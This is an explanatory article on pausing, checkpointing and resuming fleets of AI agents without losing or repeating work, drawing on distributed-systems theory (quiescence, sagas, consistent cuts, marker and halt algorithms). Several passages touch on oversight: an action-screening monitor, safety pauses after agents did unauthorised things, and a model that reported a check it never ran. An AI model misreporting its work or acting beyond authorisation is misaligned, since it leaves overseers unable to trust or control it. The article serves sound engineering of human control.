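# Pausing and resuming fleets of AI agents without losing or repeating work

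## What does it mean to pause and resume a fleet of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command, editing a file or paying a bill. A fleet is a set of agents that run together on shared work, along with any other agents and programs they start. Pausing a fleet means stopping all of it in a way that lets the work continue later, and resuming it means continuing from saved state.

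A fleet is harder to stop than a single program because its parts run at the same time, often on different machines, and because some of their actions change other people's systems, which the fleet's saved state doesn't capture. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025), in *Durable AI Loops*, compare agents with distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Each tool an agent uses may sit across a network, each question to a user interrupts the work, and each retry may repeat work already done. All three build and promote Restate, software meant to solve these problems, but the comparison holds without the product, and much of the theory relevant to pausing agents predates them by decades. Agents add one difficulty, which is that a language model may answer the same text differently the second time, so rerunning an agent from the start is not a reliable way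 to recover lost state.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text. Everything else an agent does goes through its harness, the program around the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the parts of a harness and the decisions its builder has to make, based on Joshi's own desktop harness and manual tests of ten others. The harness sends the model a request. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request to run a program or use a service, the harness runs the tool, sends the result back to the model, and repeats. Joshi calls one request plus the tool runs that follow it a step, and everything from the message that starts the work until the harness hands back control a turn. A turn ends when the model finishes, a person presses Stop, the spending cap runs out, an unrecoverable failure occurs, or the agent reaches a limit on steps (about 100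 in Joshi's harness).

The model's reply is only a request for an action. The harness may carry it out, refuse it or ask a person to approve it, so there is always a moment between the request and the action when the harness can stop. It can also stop at worse moments. Only some stopping points are safe boundaries, where stopping leaves nothing half done and no outcome unknown.

The model usually keeps nothing of the task between requests, so the harness sends it the conversation each time, or a summary once the conversation has grown too long for the model to take in. The agent's history is therefore stored in the harness's record. In Joshi's design, this record is a log that the program only adds to and from which it can rebuild the rest of the state. Pausing an agent requires a checkpoint, a durable record of state from which the run can continue, while the model can go on serving other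 customers. The hard part is preserving the state that the conversation leaves out. Joshi lists a case in which the conversation survived a summary and a restart, but the agent's task list and its list of changed files came back empty.

One reply from the model can contain several tool calls, which run side by side and finish in any order. When an agent is stopped, one call may be complete, another running and another not yet started. Joshi sorts the ways a tool call can end into 13 classes, and his harness's code distinguishes 21 outcomes within them. Some harnesses move a slow command into the background, end the turn, and start a new turn when the command finishes. Between those turns, the agent looks idle on the screen while a program it started is still changing files.

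### From one agent to a fleet

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents that it starts, usually called sub-agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes people giving work to agents that in turn delegate dozens of separate tasks. How the agents share the work affects what it takes to stop them. Ewen and colleagues describe a simple arrangement in which all the agents run in one process and one loop. Handing over to another agent then means little more than changing the instructions, the set of tools and some of the history for the next round, and stopping the process stops every agent in it. Agents may also run as separate processes, perhaps on separate machines, so that each can work and scale independently. An agent that has delegated a task can then be idle, waiting for the answer, and stopping it does not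 stop the agent that is still working on the task.

Agents that run separately depend on messages, and for some time each message is recorded only in a queue. Joshi describes some harnesses that keep the queue in memory, so a restart erases it, and others that store it with the conversation, so it survives. He also warns that in a harness with three queues (one in the program that runs the window, one in the engine that runs the loop, and one for messages from other agents), the same message can arrive twice unless something compares the queues.

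Agents that share files can depend on each other without exchanging messages. If one agent writes a list and another reads it, the reader's next action depends on what the writer wrote, even if neither agent's conversation mentions the other. Restoring only one of them to an earlier state can leave it working with a file that has changed since that state was saved.

External effects are changes outside the saved state, such as a payment or a sent e-mail. Restoring the state does not undo them. Which changes count as external depends on what the checkpoint covers. An edited file is part of the saved state if the checkpoint includes a copy of the disk, but it is external if the checkpoint holds only the conversation. A bank transfer is always external because the bank holds the authoritative record.

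In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the internal platform that the AI company Anthropic uses most. This count comes from two news reports on Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. An automatic monitor screens every action before it takes effect. It examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000.

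If all of those decisions came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, and together the agents made more than 370 a second. If a stop order took ten seconds to reach every agent, they would make about 3,700 more decisions in the meantime. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many agents work on the same thing. Most may well belong to small groups that never touch one another's files. Even so, nobody could stop that many agents by hand, one at a time.

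### Pause, crash, shutdown and rewind

Four different events interrupt a fleet, and they leave different things behind.

A planned pause is one that somebody chooses, intending to continue later, so there is time to warn the agents and save their state. The most common reason is probably that a person must approve a costly or irreversible step. Ewen and colleagues point out that an agent waiting for approval doesn't have to keep running. If a journal holds the result of each completed step, the operator can shut the agent down, pay nothing while it waits, and rebuild it when the answer comes. Conversations with customers pause in the same way, since a user may reply hours or days later. Fleets also pause when they use up their allowance. Joshi distinguishes an overloaded model provider, which calls for a wait of seconds, from an exhausted usage limit, which calls for a stop until the provider's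 stated reset time. Operators may pause a fleet to install a new version of the harness or change the model, in which case the resumed agents are not exactly the same as before. They also pause fleets for safety when agents do something nobody authorised. The best-known example is the break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

A crash can come without warning when the power fails, the network drops or the harness hits a bug, and the agent loses whatever it had not saved. Joshi observes that the program's memory, its database and the user's screen can disagree afterwards. A tool call that was running during the crash is hard to handle because the record shows that it began, but nothing shows how it ended. On restart, Joshi's harness inserts a placeholder result that marks the outcome as unknown and includes advice for the model to check before repeating the call.

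Software often restarts agents automatically after a crash, but it should not do so after a deliberate pause. If it cannot tell the two apart, it may restart agents that a person stopped on purpose. Joshi lists a case of this, in which a crash marker remains after a deliberate stop, though he grades it as something he reasoned out or saw once and did not test thoroughly.

A permanent shutdown avoids much of the difficulty of a pause because nobody needs a state to continue from. Whoever takes over from the agents still has to find out which payments went out, and any scheduled work has to be cancelled. Ewen and colleagues show an agent scheduling a job for another agent after a delay, through software that stores the request so that it survives failures. If someone shuts down only the agents that are running now, the software will still start another agent when the delay ends.

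A rewind returns a run to an earlier checkpoint to discard bad work done since then. *AgentRewind* (2026) lets the agent rewind its own run. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which hypotheses turned out false. The system then ends the current run, restores the agent's conversation and working environment from that checkpoint, and resumes the agent there. It takes model replies and tool results from before the checkpoint from the log instead of running those calls again. The system can restore only an environment it controls, so an e-mail sent after the checkpoint stays sent, and the agent won't remember writing it unless its note mentions it.

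A rewind discards work on purpose, while a pause is meant to preserve it. But if the last checkpoint was saved ten minutes before the pause, resuming from it has the same effect as an unintended ten-minute rewind. How much work a pause loses therefore depends on what the system saves and how often.

### Lost work, repeated actions, and work that runs on

An interruption can go wrong in three ways. Work can disappear, an action can happen twice, or something can keep running after the halt.

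Lost work is the most familiar problem. Ewen and colleagues note that a single network fault can wipe out everything an agent has done if none of its progress was saved. Smaller losses are harder to notice, because an agent that resumes without its list of open tasks, or without a message that was waiting in a queue, carries on with the rest as though nothing were missing.

Avoiding lost work often means repeating an action. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and stops before the bank answers. When the agent resumes, the harness may pay twice if it resends the request, or never pay if it doesn't. Repeating a web search takes a little time and perhaps a little money, but repeating a transfer costs the full amount of the transfer, so the two shouldn't follow the same rule.

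A command can keep running after the harness has recorded it as stopped. Joshi found this in his own harness when he interrupted a 30-second command while the harness was running a single job without a window. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. The harness then exited, about 30 seconds later, with a code that signals success. This happened in three runs out of three. A command with a three-second time limit also finished its work after the harness reported that it had timed out. Killing the harness outright, unlike interrupting it, stopped the command, again in three runs out of three.

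Three runs on one man's software, with no one else checking the results, don't show how common the fault is. They do show that a command can be reported as stopped when it hasn't stopped. A model that receives the result "aborted" may well run the command again, and then the action happens twice. Joshi describes a similar problem with approvals, in which a permission request stays on the screen after a stop and a person who then clicks Allow starts the step.

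In a fleet, the three failures affect more than the agent that caused them. If one agent forgets a payment, for example, another may already have told the supplier about it.

### One hundred invoices

A company with 100 invoices to pay might give the job to four agents. A coordinator hands out the invoices and keeps track of them. A checker compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, and approves or rejects it. A payer sends the money for approved invoices through the bank's payment service. A mailer then writes to tell the supplier that the money is on its way. The agents run as separate processes, send one another messages, and share a file that lists the status of every invoice.

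The checker has just approved invoice 17, for $500, when the order to pause arrives.

The checker's own record shows the approval. Its message to the payer may be unsent, waiting in a queue, or delivered. If it was delivered, the payer may not have acted on it yet, or may have called the bank and be waiting for an answer. The coordinator's state shows that it gave invoice 17 to the checker, and perhaps nothing more. The mailer could be halfway through its letter about invoice 16. The shared file contains whatever information the last agent to write to it had at the time.

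Each of these four agents can quickly save its state and stop. What information does each have at that point, and do the four saved states together describe a situation that ever existed?

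## At which points can a single agent safely stop?

Whether the four saved states fit together depends first on where each agent was in its loop when it stopped.

### One cycle of the loop

An agent can usually stop safely while the model is writing a reply. The reply hasn't triggered any tools yet, so nothing outside the agent has changed, and the harness can discard the partial text and send the same request again later. The company still pays for the discarded text, and the second reply may differ from the first.

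The first exception is that some harnesses save a few seconds by starting a tool as soon as its call is complete, before the rest of the reply has arrived. Joshi would allow this only for read-only calls. His own harness also stops those calls if it discards the reply, because otherwise a command can keep running under an identifier that the model never received. The second exception is that a harness can treat a cut-off reply as complete. Joshi's harness stored a fragment this way when the connection closed without the usual end-of-reply signal. If a fragment ends inside a tool call, the harness may run only part of a command. For example, a command to delete the folder `invoices/2024/drafts` would delete the whole year's invoices if it lost the last word.

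A good time to stop is after the model's reply is complete but before the harness runs any of the tool calls in it. The harness must have saved the reply, since the model might not write the same one again. Pauses for approval belong here. Joshi requires exactly one result for every call the model makes, so on resuming, the harness can either run the waiting call or record it as "not run" and let the model decide again. For a web search, the choice hardly matters. For a payment that has waited over a weekend, it seems safer to let the model decide again with up-to-date information, because somebody may have paid the invoice by hand.

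The worst time to stop an agent is during a tool call, and the harm depends on the tool. Killing a search loses only the results, but killing a program while it rewrites a file can leave the file half-written. If the tool call is a payment, closing the harness's connection to the bank has no effect on a request the bank has already received.

The harness could instead wait for running tools to finish, but some commands take ten minutes or more. If the harness moves slow commands into the background, the record may already contain a result for the call while the command is still running. Joshi's rule is that the Stop button should kill the current turn's processes and leave earlier background work alone. That works for interrupting one request, but pausing the agent requires handling the background work too.

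The best point to stop an agent is usually after the harness has recorded every tool result and before it sends the next request to the model. At that point, no call is outstanding and the record matches what the tools reported.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has an experimental feature that pauses an agent at two of these moments. At `after_model`, the model has issued tool calls but none has run. At `after_tools`, the tools have finished but the next request to the model hasn't gone out. The toolkit returns a checkpoint, which holds the position, the cycle number and a version number that lets the software reject an incompatible checkpoint later. The checkpoint doesn't hold the conversation, which the builder must save with a separate component for the agent to continue in a new process.

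The feature also leaves gaps. A turn without tool calls produces no checkpoint. If a reply contains several tool calls, the toolkit relies on the component that runs the tools to track which ones have finished. An interrupt, which is how an agent stops to ask a person something, skips `after_tools`. A cancel signal at either position ends the run as "cancelled" instead of returning a checkpoint. A builder who saved state only when a checkpoint arrived could therefore fail to save it when an agent pauses for approval or is stopped in an emergency.

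### Why the gap between tool calls is not always safe

Both Strands positions lie between tool calls. Such a gap is not always a safe place to stop, because one piece of work often takes several calls and the gap can fall in the middle of it.

Suppose the payer sends the money for invoice 17 with one call and writes "paid" in the shared file with the next. A pause at `after_tools` can happen between those calls. The payment and its result are both in the payer's own conversation, so the harness detects no problem. But the shared file still lists the invoice as approved, so a colleague who takes over the urgent invoices during the pause may pay it again.

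Moving data causes the same trouble. If an agent moving 10,000 supplier records to a new database in ten batches stops after the fifth, each database holds half the suppliers, even though all five calls succeeded. Similarly, if the payer stops while holding what was meant to be a brief lock on the shared file, the other three agents can't update the file until the payer resumes.

The harness can't detect any of this from the result of each call. Where the operation ends depends on the model's plan or the tools' design.

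An agent can have state left over between tool calls, such as a browser that is logged in to a bank or a command-line session with settings that later commands rely on. IBM's *Quiescing a member* describes a similar problem when taking one member out of a group of servers that run a Db2 database together. Normally the software closes a client's connection when the client's current transaction ends, but not if the client is using something that outlasts the transaction, such as a cursor that keeps its place in a list of results or a temporary table that keeps its rows. The administrator then has to remove the obstacle or stop the connection explicitly.

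A gap between tool calls is a safe boundary only if all of the following are true:

1. The harness knows how every tool call ended.
2. No operation that takes several calls is partly done.
3. The agent holds no lock, reservation or other resource that others need.
4. People outside can live with the situation as it stands, even if the pause lasts for days.

A harness with a good record can check by itself that no call has an unknown outcome. To find half-finished operations and forgotten locks, it also needs information about what the agent was trying to do. The operator could ask the model, but Joshi once saw a model report a check it had never run, and none of the harnesses he read would have caught this while the agent was running. Building the knowledge into the tools is more reliable. One tool could pay an invoice and update the shared file in a single call, and a tool that locks the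 file could always release the lock before returning. This makes dangerous gaps between calls rarer, though a tool can still fail halfway through.

A safe stopping point must allow for a pause of days, because nobody knows at the start how long a pause will last. An approval that should take an hour may take until Monday. Pausing an agent that checks a server for faults every minute leaves the server unmonitored, even if the agent stops between checks, when it has no unfinished call or operation and holds no lock.

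### Quiescence and tranquillity

Software engineers have long worked on the closely related problem of replacing one component of a running system without breaking the work in progress. The classic answer is quiescence, which Kramer and Magee defined in 1990. In *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues explain quiescence and its best-known alternative, and point out a weakness in each.

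Both ideas rest on the transaction, which here means a sequence of actions that accomplishes one task and finishes in bounded time. A transaction can start others, called sub-transactions, in other components. A component is quiescent when

- it has no transaction of its own in progress and will not start one,
- it is not serving anyone else's transaction, and
- no other component has started, or will start, a transaction that still needs it.

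An idle component can easily fail this test. To make a component quiescent, the operator has to block every other component that might need it, directly or indirectly, and let transactions already under way finish.

In the invoice job, the coordinator starts one transaction for each invoice. Invoice 17 will need the payer as soon as the checker approves it, so the payer isn't quiescent when the order to pause arrives, even if it is idle. The coordinator would first have to stop handing out invoices, and every invoice already handed out would have to end in either a rejection or a completed payment and letter.

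Vandewoude and colleagues proposed tranquillity as a less disruptive condition. The component must still be between requests and start nothing new, but other components may be in the middle of transactions, as long as each of those transactions either hasn't used the component yet or won't use it again. The payer is tranquil after the checker has approved invoice 17 but before the payer starts on it. It is tranquil again once it has paid the invoice and recorded the payment, if it won't be needed again for that invoice. It isn't tranquil if the coordinator has asked it to set aside $500 and will later ask it to release the money.

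Baresi and colleagues use a small web system to show that tranquillity can permit an unsafe update. A portal gets a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which then asks the login component to verify it. Between issuing the token and verifying it, the login component is idle. It is also tranquil, because the portal has finished with it and the processing component hasn't used it yet. If an engineer installs a version with a different encryption method during this gap, the new version can't verify the old token. Tranquillity permits the update because, under its definition, the verification is a sub-transaction of a sub-transaction and so counts as independent of the original task.

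The payer can have the same problem. Suppose it gives the coordinator a payment reference, which the coordinator passes to the mailer, and the mailer asks the payer to look up the payment date. If a new version of the payer uses a different kind of reference, the lookup fails.

Baresi and colleagues propose version consistency, which requires a transaction and all its direct and indirect sub-transactions to use the same version of the component, old or new. An engineer could then replace the payer before it starts on invoice 17 or after the mailer's lookup, but not in between. Unlike quiescence, this doesn't require the whole system to stop sending work to the payer.

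Baresi and colleagues prove that no program can look at any idle moment and always decide whether an update made then would be correct. In their example, one component calls another component's function g twice to compute g(g(2)), and the correct answer is 0. The old g always returns 0. The new g returns 1 when it receives 2, and 0 when it receives 1, so used alone it also gives the correct answer. If it receives any other number, it first runs some arbitrary program h and then returns 0. If an engineer replaces the component between the two calls, the old g has already returned 0, so the new g receives 0 and runs h. The update is correct only if h eventually finishes, and no algorithm can decide this for every possible program. Practical conditions such as quiescence therefore have to be conservative and forbid some updates that would have been correct.

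If an agent is only paused, not replaced, it may not need to be fully quiescent. When the same payer comes back with its state intact, the mailer's lookup is late but still works. Full quiescence matters most when the agent will resume with a new model or harness. Agents may also violate the theory's assumption that every transaction finishes in bounded time, because they may keep trying different approaches to a problem or wait for a person who is on holiday. An operator waiting for quiescence needs a deadline and a plan for what to do if it passes, especially because the waits can add up across a fleet.

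### Safe states in machines and vehicles

When there is no time to wait for a good stopping point, cutting everything off at once isn't necessarily the cautious choice. Engineers who design industrial machines have rules for this. The international standard IEC 60204-1, catalogued as IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines and sets out three stop categories, which manufacturers use to describe their products. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop in which power is removed immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power while it comes to rest and, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, loses it only once it is in a safe state. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on, and wenglor rules it out for emergencies.

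A machine may keep moving after its power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to keep people away while a machine coasts to a stop and to make sure it can't cause injury or damage. In a controlled stop, the motor can be used to brake the machine.

Killing the harness in the middle of a payment resembles a category 0 stop, because the bank may still process the request, much as a machine part coasts after its power is cut. Letting the paying agent receive and record the bank's answer before shutting it down is closer to category 1. In a category 2 stop, the agent would stay in memory, still logged in to the bank, until a person answers its question. That is convenient for a routine approval but a poor way to stop an agent suspected of misbehaving, because it could still act.

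An abrupt stop can be dangerous, as it is for a self-driving car that stops dead in the fast lane of a motorway. When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of those rules by the company AUTOCRYPT, says that a car that asks a person to take over and gets no response must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. A list of drafts kept by GlobalAutoRegs includes a proposal from May to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this phrase in one of the tables. The newer wording is more modest, which is reasonable because another driver can still hit a car stopped on the hard shoulder.

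Some agents need a similar fallback. An agent may have taken a website offline to repair its database, switched off an alarm for a test, or opened a firewall to copy some files. If it stops partway through, the site stays down, the alarm stays off or the firewall stays open during the pause. Before the work starts, the agent's builder should choose a state to fall back to (the EU's AI Act also uses the term "safe state", in its requirements for human oversight). For the website, this could mean putting the old version back online, which is quick and doesn't depend on finishing the repair. An ordinary program should be able to carry out the fallback without using the model, because the agent itself may have gone wrong.

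### Finishing, undoing or recording a half-done operation

When an order to pause arrives in the middle of an operation, the operator can have the agent finish it, have it undone, or record it as unresolved.

Database researchers worked out much of the theory behind finishing or undoing partly completed work in the 1980s. A long transaction holds on to parts of a database and makes shorter ones wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to make up for the steps already taken. AWS's *Saga patterns* calls these two courses continuation and compensation.

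Paying an invoice can be a saga with four steps: agents approve the invoice, send the money, mark the invoice as paid and write to the supplier. If each step releases its locks when it ends, the points between steps are good candidates for a pause. Some are still unsafe, because other people can see the half-finished state and may act on it. For example, if the agents pause right after sending the money, a colleague may find the paid invoice still listed as approved.

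Now suppose that the payer has asked the bank to send $500 for invoice 17 and has had no answer when the pause begins.

To finish the payment, the payer waits for the answer, records the bank's reference, changes the status in the shared file to "paid" and stops. The letter can wait, because the supplier will see the money arrive without it. Finishing is usually the best choice when little remains and nobody doubts that the payment is right. Even if somebody suspects that the invoice is fraudulent, waiting for the answer does no harm, because the request has already gone. The harness should limit the wait, perhaps to a minute, in case the bank never replies.

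Undoing the payment takes a compensating action, which doesn't restore everything to how it was. The company has to ask the supplier to return the $500. The supplier may take weeks or refuse, and if it does return the money, both sides' accounts will show two transfers where there should have been none. If the mailer has already sent its message, it has to send a correction. The company also has to know that the payment went through before asking for a refund, or it may ask the supplier to return money that never arrived. A pause or crash can interrupt the refund too, so the refund needs its own record.

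Some actions cannot be compensated. AxonOps, a software vendor, gives a sent e-mail and a shipped parcel as examples, and advises designers to put such steps last. In the invoice job, the letter already comes after the payment. By the same reasoning, every check that might lead to a rejection should come before the payment.

If the bank doesn't answer in time, the payer can't finish the payment or tell whether there is anything to undo. It can still record the payment as unresolved, noting that it asked the bank to pay $500 for invoice 17, the time and identifier of the request, and that the result is unknown. The coordinator marks the invoice so that no agent or colleague pays it again, and whoever picks it up later asks the bank what happened before doing anything else. The payer still hasn't stopped at a safe boundary, because the outcome is unknown, but people can see that and know whom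 to ask. Somebody has to follow up every such entry, though, and an invoice may pass its due date while it waits.

An agent that crashes while making a payment can't leave a note about it, so the harness has to write the note in an effect log before sending the payment request.

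## Which sets of saved states can a fleet be resumed from?

Suppose each of the four agents stops between tool calls, with nothing half done, and saves its state correctly. The four checkpoints can still be inconsistent with each other, because the agents save at different times and exchange messages in between.

If the harness saves the checker before it sends the approval of invoice 17, and saves the payer after it receives that approval, the payer resumes with an approval that the checker hasn't sent. The checker then sends it again, and the payer may pay twice. Or the checker may produce a different result the second time and reject an invoice that the payer is about to pay. If the harness instead saves the checker after sending and the payer before receiving, the checker has finished with the invoice and the payer has no record of it. The approval is lost unless something saved the message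 itself.

### Consistent cuts

The run of each agent is a sequence of events, such as sending a message, receiving one or running a tool. A cut *C* contains the events of each agent up to the point where the harness saved it. The cut is consistent if, for every message *m*,

receive(*m*) ∈ *C* implies send(*m*) ∈ *C*.

For the approval of invoice 17, three possible saving points for each agent give nine combinations:

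| | Payer: before receiving | Payer: after receiving | Payer: after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker: before approving** | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| **Checker: approved, not sent** | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| **Checker: after sending** | consistent, with the approval in transit | consistent | consistent |

The condition also covers longer chains of messages. If the mailer's state includes the payer's notice that it has paid invoice 17, the cut must include the payer sending that notice. It then includes everything the payer did earlier, such as receiving the approval, so it must also include the checker sending that approval.

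A cut can be consistent while messages are in transit, but the fleet may need those messages to continue. Suppose the checker's saved state shows *n* messages sent to the payer, and the payer's saved state shows *m* of them received. The cut is consistent only if *n* ≥ *m*, and messages *m* + 1 to *n* are in transit. With *n* = 17 and *m* = 16, the harness has to save the 17th message as well. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) notes an exception for systems that already cope with lost messages. If the checker repeats each approval until the payer acknowledges it, the harness doesn't have to save the messages in transit.

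### The marker algorithm

A fleet can obtain a consistent cut without stopping work. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, gave the standard method, which uses a special message called a marker. They assume a fixed set of processes connected by one-way channels. Each channel delivers every message, without errors and in the order sent, after some finite delay. The processes share neither a clock nor memory. Applied to agents, the algorithm runs as follows:

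1. An agent starts the snapshot by saving its own state. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels, before any other message on that channel.
2. When an agent that hasn't saved yet receives a marker, it saves its state and notes that the channel the marker came on is empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels, again before any other message.
3. When an agent that has already saved receives a marker, it records every message that arrived on that channel after it saved and before the marker. These are the messages in transit.
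4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel.

In the invoice job, suppose every agent can write to every other, which makes 12 channels. The coordinator starts the snapshot, and its marker reaches the payer first. The payer saves its state, which doesn't include the approval of invoice 17, and sends markers. The checker, which hasn't received a marker yet, then sends that approval. When a marker reaches the checker, the checker saves a state in which it has sent the approval, then sends a marker to the payer. Because the channel keeps messages in order, the payer receives the approval before that marker and records the approval as in transit. When the fleet resumes, the harness delivers the approval to the payer.

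If the checker receives the marker before sending the approval, it saves its state and sends its own marker ahead of the approval. The payer must therefore save its state before it reads the approval, if it hasn't already. In either order, the payer's saved state can't contain an approval that is missing from the checker's.

The snapshot finishes as long as markers can travel from the starting agent to every other agent, every marker is eventually delivered, and every agent eventually saves its state. It takes one marker per one-way channel, so 1,000 agents that can all message one another would need 999,000 markers. Channels that don't keep messages in order need a different method, such as labelling each message with whether its sender has saved yet.

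The saved states may together describe a situation that never existed. Suppose the payer saves and then asks the mailer to write about invoice 16. After that, the checker sends its approval and saves. The snapshot contains the approval but not the request, although the request came first. This is harmless because neither event depended on the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order.

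Chandy and Lamport prove this in general. They list all the events in order and consider any case where an event that followed its process's save comes directly before an event that preceded another process's save. These two events can be swapped because the first can't have sent a message that the second received. A marker would have arrived before that message and made the second process save first. Repeating the swap puts all the events that preceded a save ahead of all those that followed one, and the state between the two groups is the snapshot. The system could therefore have passed through the snapshot between the state in which the algorithm began and the state in which it ended.

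Elnozahy and colleagues add the condition that the restored state must fit what people and systems outside the fleet have already seen. In the first run above, the payer keeps working after it saves its state, so it may pay invoice 17 a minute later. A fleet restored from that snapshot would deliver the approval again.

### From a snapshot to a halt

For a planned pause, it is better for each agent to stop when it saves. *Breakpoints and Halting in Distributed Programs* (Miller and Choi, 1988) changes the marker algorithm to do this, so that programmers can stop a program running on several machines and inspect it for faults. A process that receives a halt marker sends one on each of its outgoing channels and halts. It doesn't record the messages in transit, which stay in the channels ahead of the halt markers. Miller and Choi prove that the states of the halted processes and the undelivered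 messages are exactly what the original algorithm would have recorded.

Each halt marker has a number, and a process ignores any marker whose number is no higher than that of the last marker it acted on. Otherwise, a marker left in the payer's queue from Friday's halt could stop the payer again on Monday.

A process that rarely receives messages from the others may keep running long after they have halted. In a one-way pipeline, a halt that begins at the far end never reaches the start, so a mailer with no channel back to the payer couldn't stop the payer. Miller and Choi solve both problems with a separate debugger process that never halts and has channels to and from every other process. A supervising program could do this for a fleet. It should send the halt command to the harnesses, which can stop an agent without waiting for the model to comply.

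Leaving messages in the channels works only if the channels survive the pause. Some of the harnesses Joshi describes keep their message queues in memory, so shutting one down would lose the approval even after a perfect halt.

A marker may also arrive in the middle of a tool call. Chandy and Lamport's reasoning lets a process delay its save after receiving a marker, as long as it saves before taking any further message from the same channel. *Lazy Snapshots*, by Sridhar and Sivilotti, describes a version that uses this freedom. The payer could finish paying invoice 16, update the shared file and then halt, as long as it left later messages on that channel unread. But if it needs an answer from a coordinator that has already halted, no answer will come, and the harness has to record the operation as unresolved.

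### The domino effect

It is simpler to let each harness save its agent whenever convenient, perhaps after every tenth tool call. Elnozahy and colleagues call this uncoordinated checkpointing. Its worst outcome is the domino effect, in which one agent's return to an earlier checkpoint forces another back, which forces the first back further. Here is a case with two agents:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
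| 9:00 | Checker and payer both save their starting states |
| 9:05 | Checker sends message A, and payer receives it |
| 9:10 | Payer saves |
| 9:15 | Payer sends message B, and checker receives it |
| 9:20 | Checker saves |
| 9:25 | Checker sends message C, and payer receives it |
| 9:30 | Payer saves |
| 9:35 | Payer sends message D, and checker receives it |
| 9:40 | Checker saves |
| 9:45 | Payer crashes |

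The payer goes back to 9:30, before it sent D. The checker's 9:40 checkpoint contains D, so the checker goes back to 9:20, before it sent C. The payer's 9:30 checkpoint contains C, so the payer goes back to 9:10, before it sent B. The checker's 9:20 checkpoint contains B, so the checker goes back to 9:00, before it sent A. The payer's 9:10 checkpoint contains A, so the payer goes back to 9:00 too. None of the four checkpoints taken after 9:00 can be used, and both agents lose 45 minutes of work.

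Agents that ask each other questions produce this pattern of alternating messages. The operator also has to keep old checkpoints, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed. The survey gives an upper limit of *N*(*N* + 1)/2 useful checkpoints for *N* processes, which is ten for the four invoice agents.

To find the latest set that fits together, each process attaches its current checkpoint number to every message it sends, and the receiver stores that number with its own next checkpoint. After a crash, a program uses these numbers to trace everything that depended on the lost work, and each process resumes from its latest unaffected checkpoint. In the example, that is the 9:00 checkpoint.

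### Coordinated checkpoints and message logging

Coordinated checkpoints prevent the domino effect by making the agents save as a group. In the simplest version, a coordinator asks every process to stop, clear its channels, save a tentative checkpoint and report back. Once all have reported, it tells them to make the new checkpoints permanent and delete the old ones. If one process fails halfway through, the others still have the previous set. *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents, counting a checkpoint only after the system has validated and acknowledged every part of it.

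Sometimes only part of the fleet has to save its state. In a protocol by Koo and Toueg that the survey describes, one process starts a checkpoint, and only processes that have communicated with it since the last checkpoint, directly or through others, have to save too. A company with a thousand small groups of agents could then save one group while the rest kept working.

A harness can also coordinate saves without extra messages by attaching the sender's checkpoint number to each message. A receiver with a lower number saves its state before reading the message, so checkpoints with the same number form a consistent cut. This works well for agents because a harness usually delivers messages between steps, when it can save their state. The method also works when messages arrive out of order.

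Message logging instead makes it possible to repeat the lost work exactly. If the payer could go back to 9:30 and do what it did before, it would again reach the point of sending D, and the checker wouldn't have to go back. An ordinary program can do this if its harness has logged every event whose outcome wasn't fixed in advance, such as an incoming message, because between those events the same state always leads to the same actions.

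A language model's replies are unpredictable, but they can go into the log like any other unpredictable event, along with the tool results. When the harness restarts the payer, it replays both from the log, much as *AgentRewind* does up to its chosen checkpoint. The log must cover everything that could have turned out differently, including the contents of files the agent read and the order in which parallel calls finished. According to the survey, a system that logs only messages can't replay a run that also depended on other unpredictable events.

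Developers also have to choose when the harness writes its log. Under pessimistic logging, nothing may depend on an event until its log entry is safely stored. Optimistic logging lets work continue while the entry is still in memory, so a crash can lose the entry and force other processes to roll back. The survey lists delay as the main drawback of pessimistic logging, but the delay should hardly matter for most agents, because a model often takes seconds to write a reply and a log entry usually takes milliseconds to store.

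### Barriers and supersteps

Apache Flink, an open-source system for processing continuous streams of data, routinely produces consistent cuts. *Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows* (Carbone, Fóra et al., 2015) describes the method. A coordinator regularly inserts a marker called a barrier into the incoming data, and the barrier keeps its place among the records as it travels. When a barrier arrives on one of a task's inputs, the task stops reading that input until barriers have arrived on all the others. It then saves its state, passes the barrier on and continues. Each saved state includes the effects of every record before the barrier and none after it, so there are no messages in transit to save.

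If invoices flowed one way from checker to payer to mailer, a barrier after invoice 17 would have each agent save its state once it had finished the first 17. The checker might already be on invoice 25 by the time the mailer saved, but the three saved states would still be consistent. To pause the fleet, the coordinator would hand out no invoices after the barrier.

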